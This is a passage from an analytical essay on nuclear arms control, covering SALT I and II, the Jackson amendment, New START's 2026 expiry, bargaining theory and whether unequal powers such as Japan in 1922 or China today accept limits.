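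American negotiators wanted to count only intercontinental weapons. They argued that American aircraft in Europe countered Soviet medium-range missiles and honoured promises to allies, and that bargaining the aircraft away would damage those promises.

Each side's definition made sense from its own position. To the Soviet Union, a bomb dropped on Kiev would do the same damage whether the aircraft had taken off from England or Nebraska. But the Soviet definition would have limited the weapons defending Western Europe but not those threatening it. Counting everything on both sides would have turned a two-country negotiation over long-range weapons into one about the whole nuclear balance in Europe.

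According to Garthoff, the deadlock convinced both governments that they could not get a comprehensive agreement on offensive weapons soon. Kissinger and Dobrynin began to explore a smaller one in secret, without telling the American delegation. Their May 1971 compromise called for a full treaty on ABMs and only "certain" limits on offensive weapons, so nobody had to define the whole category.

The final text avoids settling the wider meaning of "strategic" by defining only one weapon, the ICBM, as a land-based missile whose range exceeds the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. Article VII adds that nothing in the agreement prejudices the scope of later limits. The agreement could therefore leave out forward-based systems, and the United States could keep them, without the Soviet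 Union conceding that they were not strategic.

SALT I also left out heavy bombers. Kissinger's office attributed this largely to the same dispute, since Moscow would not discuss American heavy bombers separately from the tactical aircraft in Europe. The omission kept the most visible American advantage out of the published ceilings and made the agreement look more lopsided than the forces were.

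William Van Cleave, who had advised the American delegation until 1971, thought the Soviet position was mostly a bargaining trick. He told Senator Jackson's subcommittee, in testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1973), that Soviet negotiators took extreme positions so that they could later drop them as "major 'concessions'". He said Americans had let Moscow redefine the subject by discussing "forward-based systems" at all. He may have been right about the tactics, but the Soviet claim looks more like a real grievance than a bluff. Semenov was still pressing it on the day of the signing, when there was nothing left to trade it for, and American officials expected to hear it again in SALT II.

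### Why the ABM limits were equal

The companion ABM Treaty allowed each side 100 interceptors to defend its capital and 100 to defend a field of ICBMs. Moorer contrasted these small, equal limits with the large, unequal ones on offensive missiles.

Equal limits were easy to accept here because neither country had built much. The Soviet Union had 64 launchers around Moscow. The United States had none in service and one nearly complete site, at Grand Forks in North Dakota. Each could keep what it had and build what the other had, so neither had to destroy a working system. Kissinger argued that the 36 interceptors the Soviet Union could still add around Moscow made no practical difference to whether American missiles could hit the city.

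Garthoff's *SALT Treaties* explains that both governments also doubted the available missile defences were worth their cost. The Nixon administration had another reason to accept a low limit. It admitted in its briefing notes that it "could not get full Safeguard through Congress under any circumstances", while the Soviet Union might have gone on to build a nationwide defence. A higher equal limit would have been worse for Washington. Kissinger pointed out that an effective defence of American missile sites would have meant allowing the Soviets one too, and its radars might have become the basis of a nationwide system. In 1974 each country gave up one site, and the next year the United States mothballed its Grand Forks site as too expensive.

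Offensive forces were much harder to equalise. Equal numbers would have required the United States to build some 650 launchers or the Soviet Union to give up that many. American negotiators suggested reductions to a common level, but Moscow rejected them, particularly because of the American lead in warheads. Each American missile carried several warheads and each Soviet missile carried one, so Moscow would have seen equal launcher numbers as American superiority. With a freeze at existing levels, the two sides did not have to decide what counted as equal.

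### Five years

The ABM Treaty had no end date, but the Interim Agreement was to last five years, until October 1977, unless a fuller agreement replaced it. The short term made the inequality much easier for the United States to accept, because it would not have added new missile submarines or ICBMs in that time anyway. Even with maximum effort, it could not have produced a new missile submarine before 1978 or 1979, and the Pentagon had no plans for more ICBMs.

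In *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, sent from the Moscow summit, Kissinger told his deputy, Alexander Haig, that the agreement capped Soviet numbers for "precisely the period" before the United States could begin adding Trident submarines. By then it might also have a new bomber, the B-1, and a better defence for its missile silos. Kissinger's office expected the prospect of these weapons to keep Moscow interested in a second agreement.

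The Soviet Union also had reasons to like a short term. It could finish what it was already building, keep pressing its claim about forward-based systems and develop better missiles. By early 1973 it was testing three new ICBMs. Each side could therefore hope that weapons outside the limits would improve its position before the limits expired.

Smith tied the temporary agreement to the permanent one. On 9 May he warned the Soviet delegation that if the two countries had not agreed on more complete offensive limits within five years, American "supreme interests could be jeopardized", which would be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty. The threat had some force because the Soviet Union wanted to keep American missile defences limited. But Hoeber (1972), in the RAND Corporation assessment *SALT I*, considered the withdrawal option destabilising because using it after years of reassurance would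 signal to the world that the superpowers were in crisis. A president would therefore hesitate to withdraw.

Nitze doubted that the United States would have anything left to bargain with when the five-year agreement expired. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he expected Congress to stop funding the weapons that had brought Moscow to an agreement, leaving the president in a worse position to negotiate the next one. He was partly right. In 1972 Defense Secretary Laird said the country must continue Trident, the B-1 and a new missile-site defence. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) noted that only Trident was still viable by 1977.

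### Had Nixon signed away superiority?

In its briefing notes, the administration anticipated the charge that the agreement "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority", because the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs while the Americans could not catch up in missiles. Senator Jackson made much the same case on the day of the signing, saying that the agreement froze the United States at a 4-to-1 disadvantage in missile payload and allowed the Soviet Union to equal and then greatly surpass the American submarine fleet. Hoeber was more worried about appearances. He argued that even if Soviet superiority was only apparent, writing it into an agreement could weaken allies' will to support American positions.

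Kissinger answered that critics should compare the agreement with what would have happened without one. The Soviet Union had been deploying about 200 ICBMs a year and building eight or nine missile submarines. In five more years it could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines carrying over 1,000 missiles. The agreement limited it to 62 submarines and ended the growth of the SS-9 force. Kissinger wrote that the agreement "stops nothing on our side that we had planned". He also asked what programme Jackson had ever supported that would have changed the numbers.

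The Soviet Union had already built its lead or was building it when SALT I was signed, and the United States had no plan to match it, which is a good answer to the charge that the agreement gave Moscow that lead. Jackson's payload ratio also left out bombers, and counting them made total payload roughly even.

The claim that the agreement stopped the Soviet build-up was too strong. Moorer expected the Soviet Union to have about 560 missiles on nuclear-powered submarines by mid-1973, so it could add nearly 400 more and still comply if it scrapped its old ICBMs. The administration also conceded in its notes on new ICBMs that "perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers". If so, the ICBM freeze only kept them from changing their minds later. The United States gave up no programme under the Interim Agreement, but because of the ABM Treaty the Pentagon ended construction at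 its second Safeguard site, in Montana, and cancelled work on two more.

### How long did the offsets last?

The agreement protected the Soviet lead in launchers, because the United States had promised not to build more, but it did not protect the American advantages that offset that lead. Once the Soviet Union had MIRVs, its extra launchers would also give it extra warheads, as Nitze had warned. Garthoff estimated that the United States was about five years ahead in MIRVs, which was roughly the planned length of the agreement.

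Soviet engineers started closing the gap well before that. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying the first of four new ICBMs, three of them with MIRVs. One, the SS-19, was more than 60 per cent larger by volume than the light missile it replaced. American negotiators had tried to prevent this by proposing a limit of 79 cubic metres for light missiles, but Moscow had refused. The agreement limited increases in silo size, which both sides took to mean no more than 10 to 15 per cent, but did not define a heavy missile. Washington stated its own definition and hoped that Moscow would respect it. The SS-19 broke no agreed rule, but American officials felt cheated, and the episode made the next Senate less willing to rely on definitions that Moscow had not accepted.

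The American warhead advantage lasted longer than critics expected. In 1969 the United States had about 2.8 warheads for every Soviet one. By 1977 the ratio had fallen to just under two, but the American lead had grown from about 2,700 warheads to nearly 4,900, because American MIRVs entered service first and in large numbers. The United States also kept its advantages in bombers and forward-based aircraft. Smith had told senators that the Soviet Union could not come close to destroying 95 per cent of American ICBMs within five years, and the Congressional Budget Office's later calculations support his claim.

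The offset against Soviet throw-weight did wear out, because it depended on Soviet missiles carrying one inaccurate warhead each, and by 1977 the newest ones no longer did. So the bargain was defensible for five years but would have been a poor one for fifteen. As early as February 1970, when Dobrynin recommended starting with a simple agreement, Smith warned him that it might merely lead to a race in quality, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The fuller agreement meant to deal with that race was not ready when the Interim Agreement's term ended in October 1977, and Carter and Brezhnev did not sign it until June 1979.

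## Why did Congress demand equal ceilings after SALT I?

Nixon sent the Interim Agreement to both houses of Congress in the summer of 1972. Senator Jackson had attacked its unequal ceilings on the day of the signing, but he proposed an amendment about the next agreement rather than trying to defeat this one. Under the amendment, Congress would ask the president to seek a treaty that would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" those allowed to the Soviet Union, with the equal limits of the ABM Treaty as the model.

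The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). Eleven days later, the House accepted the Senate's version of the resolution by 308 to 4 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*). The amendment did not bind the president, since it only "urges and requests". But the next agreement was to be a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators could always block it, and Jackson's amendment had 44 sponsors.

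### Advantages that were not in the text

Jackson's opponents could quote the administration against him. In the Senate debate (Congressional Record, *Senate—Thursday, September 14, 1972*, 1972), Senator John Sherman Cooper read out Kissinger's statement that any judgement of the overall balance had to include "those forces not in the agreement", such as bombers and forward-based systems. Secretary of State William Rogers had testified that numbers alone were not "an illuminating or useful measure". William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, offered a substitute calling for "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency" and taking account of quality as well as quantity. The Senate rejected it, 48 to 38.

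Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, then tried to strike the word "intercontinental", which would have brought American aircraft in Europe and on carriers into the comparison. He lost 51 to 38. Frank Church of Idaho said Jackson's method "strives for inequality in the name of equality" and compared it to weighing gold with some of the bags left off the scale.

Church also stated the parity thesis plainly. He said the talks had succeeded only because the two countries had reached approximate equality, since a much weaker side would stay away, knowing it could not bargain. He recalled that Kosygin had returned to the principle of equality "again and again" when they met at the Kremlin in July 1971. Nearly everyone in the debate claimed to want equality, but they disagreed about what to count.

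Jackson had three good reasons for counting launchers. The American lead in MIRVs was temporary, while the Soviet lead in launchers and throw-weight might last. The United States could not tell how many warheads a Soviet missile carried or how accurate it was, so a treaty could not limit either. The United States could also lose its overseas bases, as it had recently lost those in France and Libya. The verification point is the strongest, but while it justifies leaving accuracy out of a treaty, it does not justify ignoring accuracy when judging who is ahead.

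Jackson's main advantage was political. He only had to cite the ICBM ceilings, 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. A senator who defended them had to explain warheads, guidance, bombers and submarine bases, none of which the ceilings covered, and then persuade voters that these would still offset the Soviet lead in missiles years later. In *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Krepon calls the amendment "motherhood and apple pie" and argues that Jackson wanted to become the judge of whatever came next.

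Jackson's standard shifted during the debate. In the quotations Krepon collected, he asked on 3 August for equal numbers of land- and sea-based missiles. By 11 August he wanted equal numbers of launchers with some allowance for throw-weight, and by 7 September he had added bombers.

The White House supported the amendment, but on 9 August its press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, declined to endorse Jackson's view that the amendment kept nuclear forces in Europe out of the next talks. A press account reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) suggests a bargain in which the administration accepted numerical equality after Jackson dropped a harsher proposal, which threatened to cancel the agreement if the Soviet Union continued a huge build-up.

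A legislature can therefore reject a balance that satisfies the experts. Kissinger, Rogers and the Joint Chiefs weighed everything each side could use and found the American position sound. Senators also had to consider whether they could defend the published numbers at home. In 1972 Congress approved unequal ceilings for five years, by enormous majorities, but it would not accept them in a permanent treaty.

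### Two meanings of "essential equivalence"

When SALT II opened in Geneva on 21 November 1972, the United States officially sought an equal total of ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, with each side free to choose its own mix. The U.S. Department of Defense history calls this "equal aggregates". Jackson's amendment may not have been the only cause, since officials had been preparing their position for months, but they knew they would need the votes of senators who had backed it. Nixon let Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks, General Edward Rowny.

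By early 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was using another phrase, "essential equivalence". He told journalists that the United States would do whatever was needed to maintain it, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. He later told Congress that it meant symmetry in the "factors which contribute to the effectiveness of strategic weapons" and in the factors that shaped how other countries saw the balance. These are early official uses of the phrase, though he may not have coined it.

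"Essential equivalence" can simply mean equal agreed totals. Schlesinger meant an overall balance between forces that differed in kind, which is harder to define and can lead to the opposite judgment of the same agreement. SALT I set unequal totals, but it might have met Schlesinger's standard if American accuracy and warheads made up for having fewer launchers. An agreement that gave each side 2,400 launchers could fall short of his standard if one side's missiles lifted several times as much as the other's.

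In practice, Schlesinger also wanted rough equality in throw-weight. He argued that equal numbers of launchers or warheads would not protect American forces, and his department pressed Moscow to limit or stop production of heavy missiles. Critics saw a double standard. *Inessential Equivalence, Rigid Response, Firing on Warning, and Waste* (1975), in the Federation of American Scientists' Public Interest Report, complained that essential equivalence had become "strict equivalence" wherever the United States was behind.

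The complaint has some merit, because an overall balance should allow a Soviet lead in one area to offset an American lead in another. But Schlesinger had a reason to treat throw-weight differently. He shared Nitze's fear that the Soviet Union would use its lead in throw-weight to gain a lead in warheads.

### From Moscow to Vladivostok

In March 1974 Brezhnev suggested to Kissinger in Moscow that they extend the Interim Agreement, with its unequal limits, to 1980 and allow each side to put MIRVs on 1,000 missiles. Kissinger replied that extending the agreement as it stood was "quite impossible in present conditions in the United States" and would "strengthen Senator Jackson", according to the record published by the Office of the Historian.

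Negotiators often find it useful to cite a hostile legislature, and Kissinger had other objections. He said that Soviet missiles would carry more and heavier warheads than American ones. Brezhnev answered that his own general staff said exactly the same about American missiles. Kissinger also said that the United States might have finished 80 per cent of its MIRV programme while the Soviet Union had not started, so a limit of 1,000 would look to Americans like a five-year pause to let Moscow catch up. Equal numbers could therefore also be hard to defend if they stopped the side that was ahead.

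In November 1974 Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, met Brezhnev near Vladivostok, and they agreed on equal totals. Each side could have 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs.

Both leaders dropped a long-standing demand to reach the accord. Ford accepted that the Soviet Union would keep its heavy missiles. Brezhnev stopped insisting on counting forward-based systems, although in March he had shown Kissinger a map of them and complained that they covered more than half of the European part of his country. Firmage and Henry, in a law article on the accord, listed the omission of these systems, and of British and French forces, among its short-term advantages for the United States.

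The equal ceiling was also high. In 1972 American officials had considered a common total of about 1,500, the American level of about 2,200, or the Soviet level of about 2,500. The Vladivostok figure was close to the Soviet level, so it required the Soviet Union to give up about 100 delivery vehicles and allowed the United States to add about 200, which Kissinger had doubted Congress would pay for. Senator Edmund Muskie had warned in the 1972 debate that Jackson's formula would either wreck the talks or make both sides build up to parity in everything. Neither happened at Vladivostok, but the United States was unlikely to use the right it gained to equal numbers.

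### What lay beneath the equal totals of SALT II

Turning the Vladivostok accord into a treaty took almost five more years, mainly because the two leaders had not dealt clearly with some weapons. By September 1977 the negotiators had agreed on a three-part structure, according to a history of the talks posted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). A treaty lasting until 1985 would contain the Vladivostok limits, a protocol lasting about three years would cover the hardest disputes, including cruise missiles, and a joint statement would guide later talks.

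The text that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, set one limit inside another:

| What each side could have | Maximum |
|---|---|
| All strategic delivery vehicles | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 |
| Missiles with MIRVs plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
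| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 |
| ICBMs with MIRVs | 820 |

The Soviet Union had more than 2,500 delivery vehicles and would have had to scrap at least 250, while the United States had about 2,100 in service and would have given up almost nothing. Jackson had won on the totals, but inequalities remained in the definitions and in what the treaty left out.

The treaty's rules on heavy missiles were the same for both countries but affected them differently. Neither could build new fixed ICBM launchers or convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, which preserved the Soviet monopoly on heavy missiles that Kissinger complained about in 1979. With ten warheads each, the most the treaty allowed on any ICBM, the 308 Soviet heavy missiles could carry 3,080 warheads, more than the whole American ICBM force carried. The treaty finally defined a heavy missile, as one heavier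 than the heaviest light missile then deployed, the SS-19. The SS-19 had angered American officials after SALT I, and it now officially counted as light.

The SALT II list of heavy bombers named the American B-52 and B-1 and two older Soviet types, but not the Tu-22M, a newer Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire. American critics thought it could reach the United States under some conditions, while Moscow insisted it was a medium-range aircraft. Brezhnev separately assured Carter that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire intercontinental range or build more than the current 30 a year.

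Cruise missiles are pilotless weapons that fly like aircraft, and the United States was ahead in them. A bomber armed with long-range cruise missiles counted as one delivery vehicle, although such bombers could carry an average of 28. The United States could therefore have 1,200 missiles with MIRVs and still equip 120 bombers with up to 3,360 cruise missiles. The protocol barred both countries from deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea, but only until the end of 1981, and the first American ground-launched ones did not reach Europe until 1983.

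**Forward-based systems.** American fighter-bombers in Europe and on carriers stayed outside the totals, as Jackson had wanted and Brezhnev had not.

So SALT II still depended on offsetting asymmetries, much as SALT I had, but senators no longer had to explain why the Soviet number was higher. Krepon writes that Jackson still found the Carter administration "woefully deficient" by his standards, and the heavy missiles plainly failed his test of equal launchers adjusted for throw-weight. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote. It never voted on the treaty, so nobody knows whether equal totals would have been enough to win approval. In October 1987, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported, senators voted 55 to 44 against setting aside a proposal that would have made President Reagan keep to parts of the unratified treaty, a majority but well short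 of the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty.

### New START and its expiry

Later strategic treaties kept the equal totals. The Senate approved New START, the last of them, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. According to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026), the treaty limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. It also left some inequality, because each bomber counted as one warhead however many it carried, and the treaty did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had far more.

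The two governments extended New START for five years in 2021. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the limits, according to PBS News' *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the central limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

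No binding agreement replaced New START. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", and his officials wanted it to include China. But the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits that month. American and Russian negotiators meeting in the United Arab Emirates had agreed only that talks should start quickly, according to Africanews' *US, Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026). Wolf's *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits* (2026) reported on 11 February that Moscow would keep to the old limits as long as Washington did.

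## Have clearly unequal powers agreed to limits?

American officials want the next nuclear treaty to include China, which has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. If rough parity is a strict precondition for arms control, they will have to wait until China catches up. SALT can't settle the question, because the Soviet Union had already matched the United States in missiles before it signed. Treaties between clearly unequal states and China's own refusals to take part are better tests.

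### Why shifting power spoils bargains

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how two governments can agree about who is stronger and still fail to strike a bargain. Suppose A and B are arguing over something they could divide, such as territory. A is growing stronger, so it would win a war this year with probability p₁ and a war in any later year with a higher probability, p₂. War would reduce B's payoff by c. Both governments value a payoff next year at a fraction δ of the same payoff this year.

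Next year A will use its new strength to demand the largest share that B would concede without fighting, which works out at p₂ + c(1 − δ). B can see this coming. The most A can offer now is to let B have everything for one year. A might promise to stay modest afterwards, but nobody could hold it to that. B therefore does better by fighting now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

If δ is 0.9 and war would cost B as much as losing the whole prize for two years, the right-hand side is 0.02. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 30 to 60 per cent, the left-hand side is 0.24 and B attacks. If it will rise only to 35 per cent, the left-hand side is 0.015 and B does not attack. In the first case, B attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even though neither government has misjudged the other.

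Fearon's reasoning about war also applies to arms limits. A limit that stops A's growth would remove B's reason to attack. But A would want compensation every year for the strength it had given up, and B would have little reason to keep providing it once the limit had left A weak. Powell (2006) argues that bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power raises the same basic problem as Fearon's rising state, and weapons are an obvious example. A laggard should therefore want concessions that the leader cannot easily reverse, such as scrapped ships.

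### What inspectors might see

Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this explanation is incomplete, because a government could prove it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere. But those inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable or how little ammunition it holds.

In their model, a deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal. If τ_min is the least monitoring that would deter cheating and τ_max is the most that the inspected state can safely allow, a deal is possible only when

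τ_min ≤ τ_max

Weapons that are small, quick to build or similar to civilian goods raise τ_min. Other secrets kept at the same sites lower τ_max. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They don't need inspectors if spying and satellite images provide enough information from outside.

The two sides need not be equal in the model, but weakness can make inspection more dangerous for the weaker side. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived and question the office that guarded him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. In the 1930s, British officials opposed inspections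 partly because they would expose what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Coe and Vaynman also offer a rival explanation for the timing of SALT. They argue that the proposed 1964 freeze failed because it needed inspectors, and that SALT I succeeded because satellites had since made them unnecessary. Tsarapkin's private hint in 1964 supports this explanation, but Moscow's silence in March 1967, when Washington did not ask for inspectors, counts against it.

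### When a laggard should sign

The trajectory version of the parity thesis allows a laggard to sign when catching up looks hopeless or too expensive. Bargaining theory suggests two other reasons, which apply even to a laggard that could catch up. The limit may restrain the leader more than the laggard, which would narrow the gap. The leader may also offer something else in return, such as bases, territory or trade. These reasons can add up, so a laggard might accept a mediocre limit and a modest concession if the race was also expensive. In every case, the risk of exposing secrets to inspectors is a reason not to sign.

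One treaty can refute the claim that unequal powers never accept limits, but a handful of cases cannot show how often they do. Historians have also studied the famous agreements far more closely than the offers that never led to one. Causes are hard to separate because, as Maurer points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, policymakers have usually pursued several aims through the same agreement. A treaty that fits one explanation may therefore fit others equally well.

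### The Washington Naval Treaty

At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap thirty American battleships and battlecruisers, built or under construction, if Britain and Japan made cuts too. The treaty that followed in February 1922 limited the total tonnage of these "capital ships":

| | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
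| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |

France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each.

Japan's naval staff wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which they considered the minimum for defeating an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific, but Japan got 60 per cent. American codebreakers were reading Japanese telegrams and knew that Japan would accept this, so Hughes had no need to offer more.

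In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without a major base west of Hawaii, an American fleet fighting near Japan would have been far from its repair yards, which would have offset some of the disadvantage of Japan's 60 per cent ratio. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap.

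The limits also held back the United States, which had the money and shipyards to increase its lead. Japan was already spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. Its navy minister and chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, reasoned that Japan could not fight the United States without foreign loans, and only the United States could provide them. He could accept an unequal limit because a continued naval race would probably have left Japan further behind.

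No country had to admit inspectors. Capital ships took years to build, mostly in the open, and Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty as calling checks on the number of ships and the size of their guns "clearly unnecessary". The powers also discussed limits on armies and aircraft, which would have required intrusive inspections, but agreed on none. The United States, like Britain, had something to hide, and American officials feared that inspections would show Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

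Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio, and they objected more strongly after the London treaty of 1930 extended unequal limits to heavy cruisers. A right-wing nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had backed that treaty, and Hamaguchi later died of his wounds. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and opponents of the treaties took control of the navy. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. At the next naval conference it demanded the same upper limit for every power, and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. The Washington limits expired at the end of that year.

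This case refutes the strong version of the parity thesis, at least if equality means equal forces. Japan accepted a binding limit at three-fifths of its rivals' strength and kept to the capital ship limits for well over a decade. The case also refutes the narrow version, because the navies were unequal in what the treaty counted. A defender of the strong version could reply that Japan had something close to parity in its own waters. But that reduces the claim to saying that each side must feel able to defend itself. American officials argued this in the NSSM-28 study without requiring equality.

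Japan's decision to sign supports the trajectory version, but its decision to leave only partly fits it. In 1934 Japan was still much poorer than the United States and unlikely to win a naval race. The main change was in who held power in Tokyo and how much risk they would accept.

### The test ban of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and bombers, but the two were roughly even in the kinds of testing the treaty banned. Each had carried out more than 200 such tests, and in 1961 the Soviet Union had set off the largest bomb ever, at about 50 megatons.

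The case therefore supports the narrow version. It is only a weak counterexample to the strong version, because the treaty did not limit either side's forces. The treaty is also consistent with the trajectory version, because it left Moscow free to catch up and to keep testing underground.

A complete ban had failed because the two sides could not agree on inspections. American negotiators wanted at least seven a year to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, more than twice as many as Khrushchev had offered. The partial ban needed no inspectors because it covered explosions that other countries could usually detect from outside. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this pattern.

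China, which had no bomb yet, refused to sign and denounced the treaty as a fraud that would protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system, so China had some reason to be suspicious. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the treaty was signed. Its refusal is good evidence for the trajectory version, because the treaty would have obstructed a weaker power that was about to catch up, at least to the extent of having a bomb.

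China's later conduct fits the strong version less well. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, after conducting 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. The treaty has never entered into force and China has not ratified it, so its signature is weaker evidence than acceptance of a binding limit would be. China had finished a last series of tests shortly before signing, and it seems to have wanted a force that met its own needs rather than equality in testing.

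### The INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union, which led in this class of missile, destroyed 1,846 and the United States destroyed 846.

Geography helps explain why Moscow agreed. The American missiles in Western Europe could hit the Soviet Union, and the fastest, the Pershing II, could do so within minutes. The Soviet missiles could hit America's allies but not the continental United States. Moscow gave up more missiles, but it removed a threat to its own territory and kept the intercontinental missiles it needed to deter Washington.

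Disputes over inspection nearly prevented the agreement. Satellites could count silos, but INF missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators demanded the right to inspect any place at any time. The Soviet government refused because it feared exposing secrets about weapons the treaty would not cover. American officials eventually decided that their proposal was too dangerous, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

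According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators solved the problem in the second round. The United States proposed continuous monitoring at only one production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. Some cheating would still have been possible, but both governments thought the limits were verifiable enough and the inspections safe enough.

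The INF Treaty does not test the strong version, because the superpowers had rough parity overall by 1987. It refutes the narrow version if that version requires the two sides to start out equal in the weapons they limit, but not if it requires only equal ceilings, since both ended at zero. The treaty also qualifies the trajectory version. The United States proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, before it had deployed any of its new ones in Europe, and signed while it was still adding them. It had no reason to finish catching up when the agreement would close the gap without further deployments. A lagging power objects to limits that preserve its inferiority rather than to limits in general.

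The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. It accused Russia of cheating, and American officials also complained that the treaty had never restricted China, which had built up a large force of the kind of missile the treaty banned.

### China's refusal to join nuclear limits

China is the closest of these cases to the AI question, because it involves the same two governments, and China is behind in both nuclear weapons and AI. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), but those totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts Russia's usable stockpile at about 4,400, and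 its global figures imply about 3,700 for the United States, roughly six times as many as China has.

China is closing the gap slowly and added only about 20 warheads in 2025. The Pentagon still expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, but even that would be about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the build-up will produce parity, although some American officials call China a future nuclear "peer".

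As in 1969, the comparison depends on what one counts. China already has more ICBM launchers than either the United States or Russia, but it keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, and many of its new silos may be empty.

Beijing's stated reason for staying out of disarmament talks is the size of the gap. On 16 October 2026 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's nuclear forces were nowhere near the scale of the American and Russian ones. Asking China to join the talks "at this stage" was therefore unfair, unreasonable and unworkable, according to Eastmoney's *特朗普称美国正与俄罗斯、中国就无核化进行对话 外交部回应* (2026). She added that the United States, with its huge arsenal, had a special responsibility to disarm first.

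That is close to the strong version of the parity thesis but not identical, because China has traditionally demanded deep American and Russian cuts before it joins and has not said that the three arsenals must be equal. Its refusal also fits the trajectory version, since China has the resources to keep building and a freeze would stop it. The narrow version is harder to judge. A treaty that counted only ICBM launchers would start with China level or ahead, so a Chinese refusal would be evidence against the narrow version.

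China may have reasons other than inferiority to refuse limits. It has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, and inspectors could help an enemy locate a small force that depends partly on concealment. American plans for Golden Dome, a missile defence system that SIPRI says could cost $1.2 trillion, give Beijing another reason to keep building, because a small force is easier to intercept. Political disputes can also stop talks. The nuclear balance hardly changed after American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in November 2023, but China declined to continue them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

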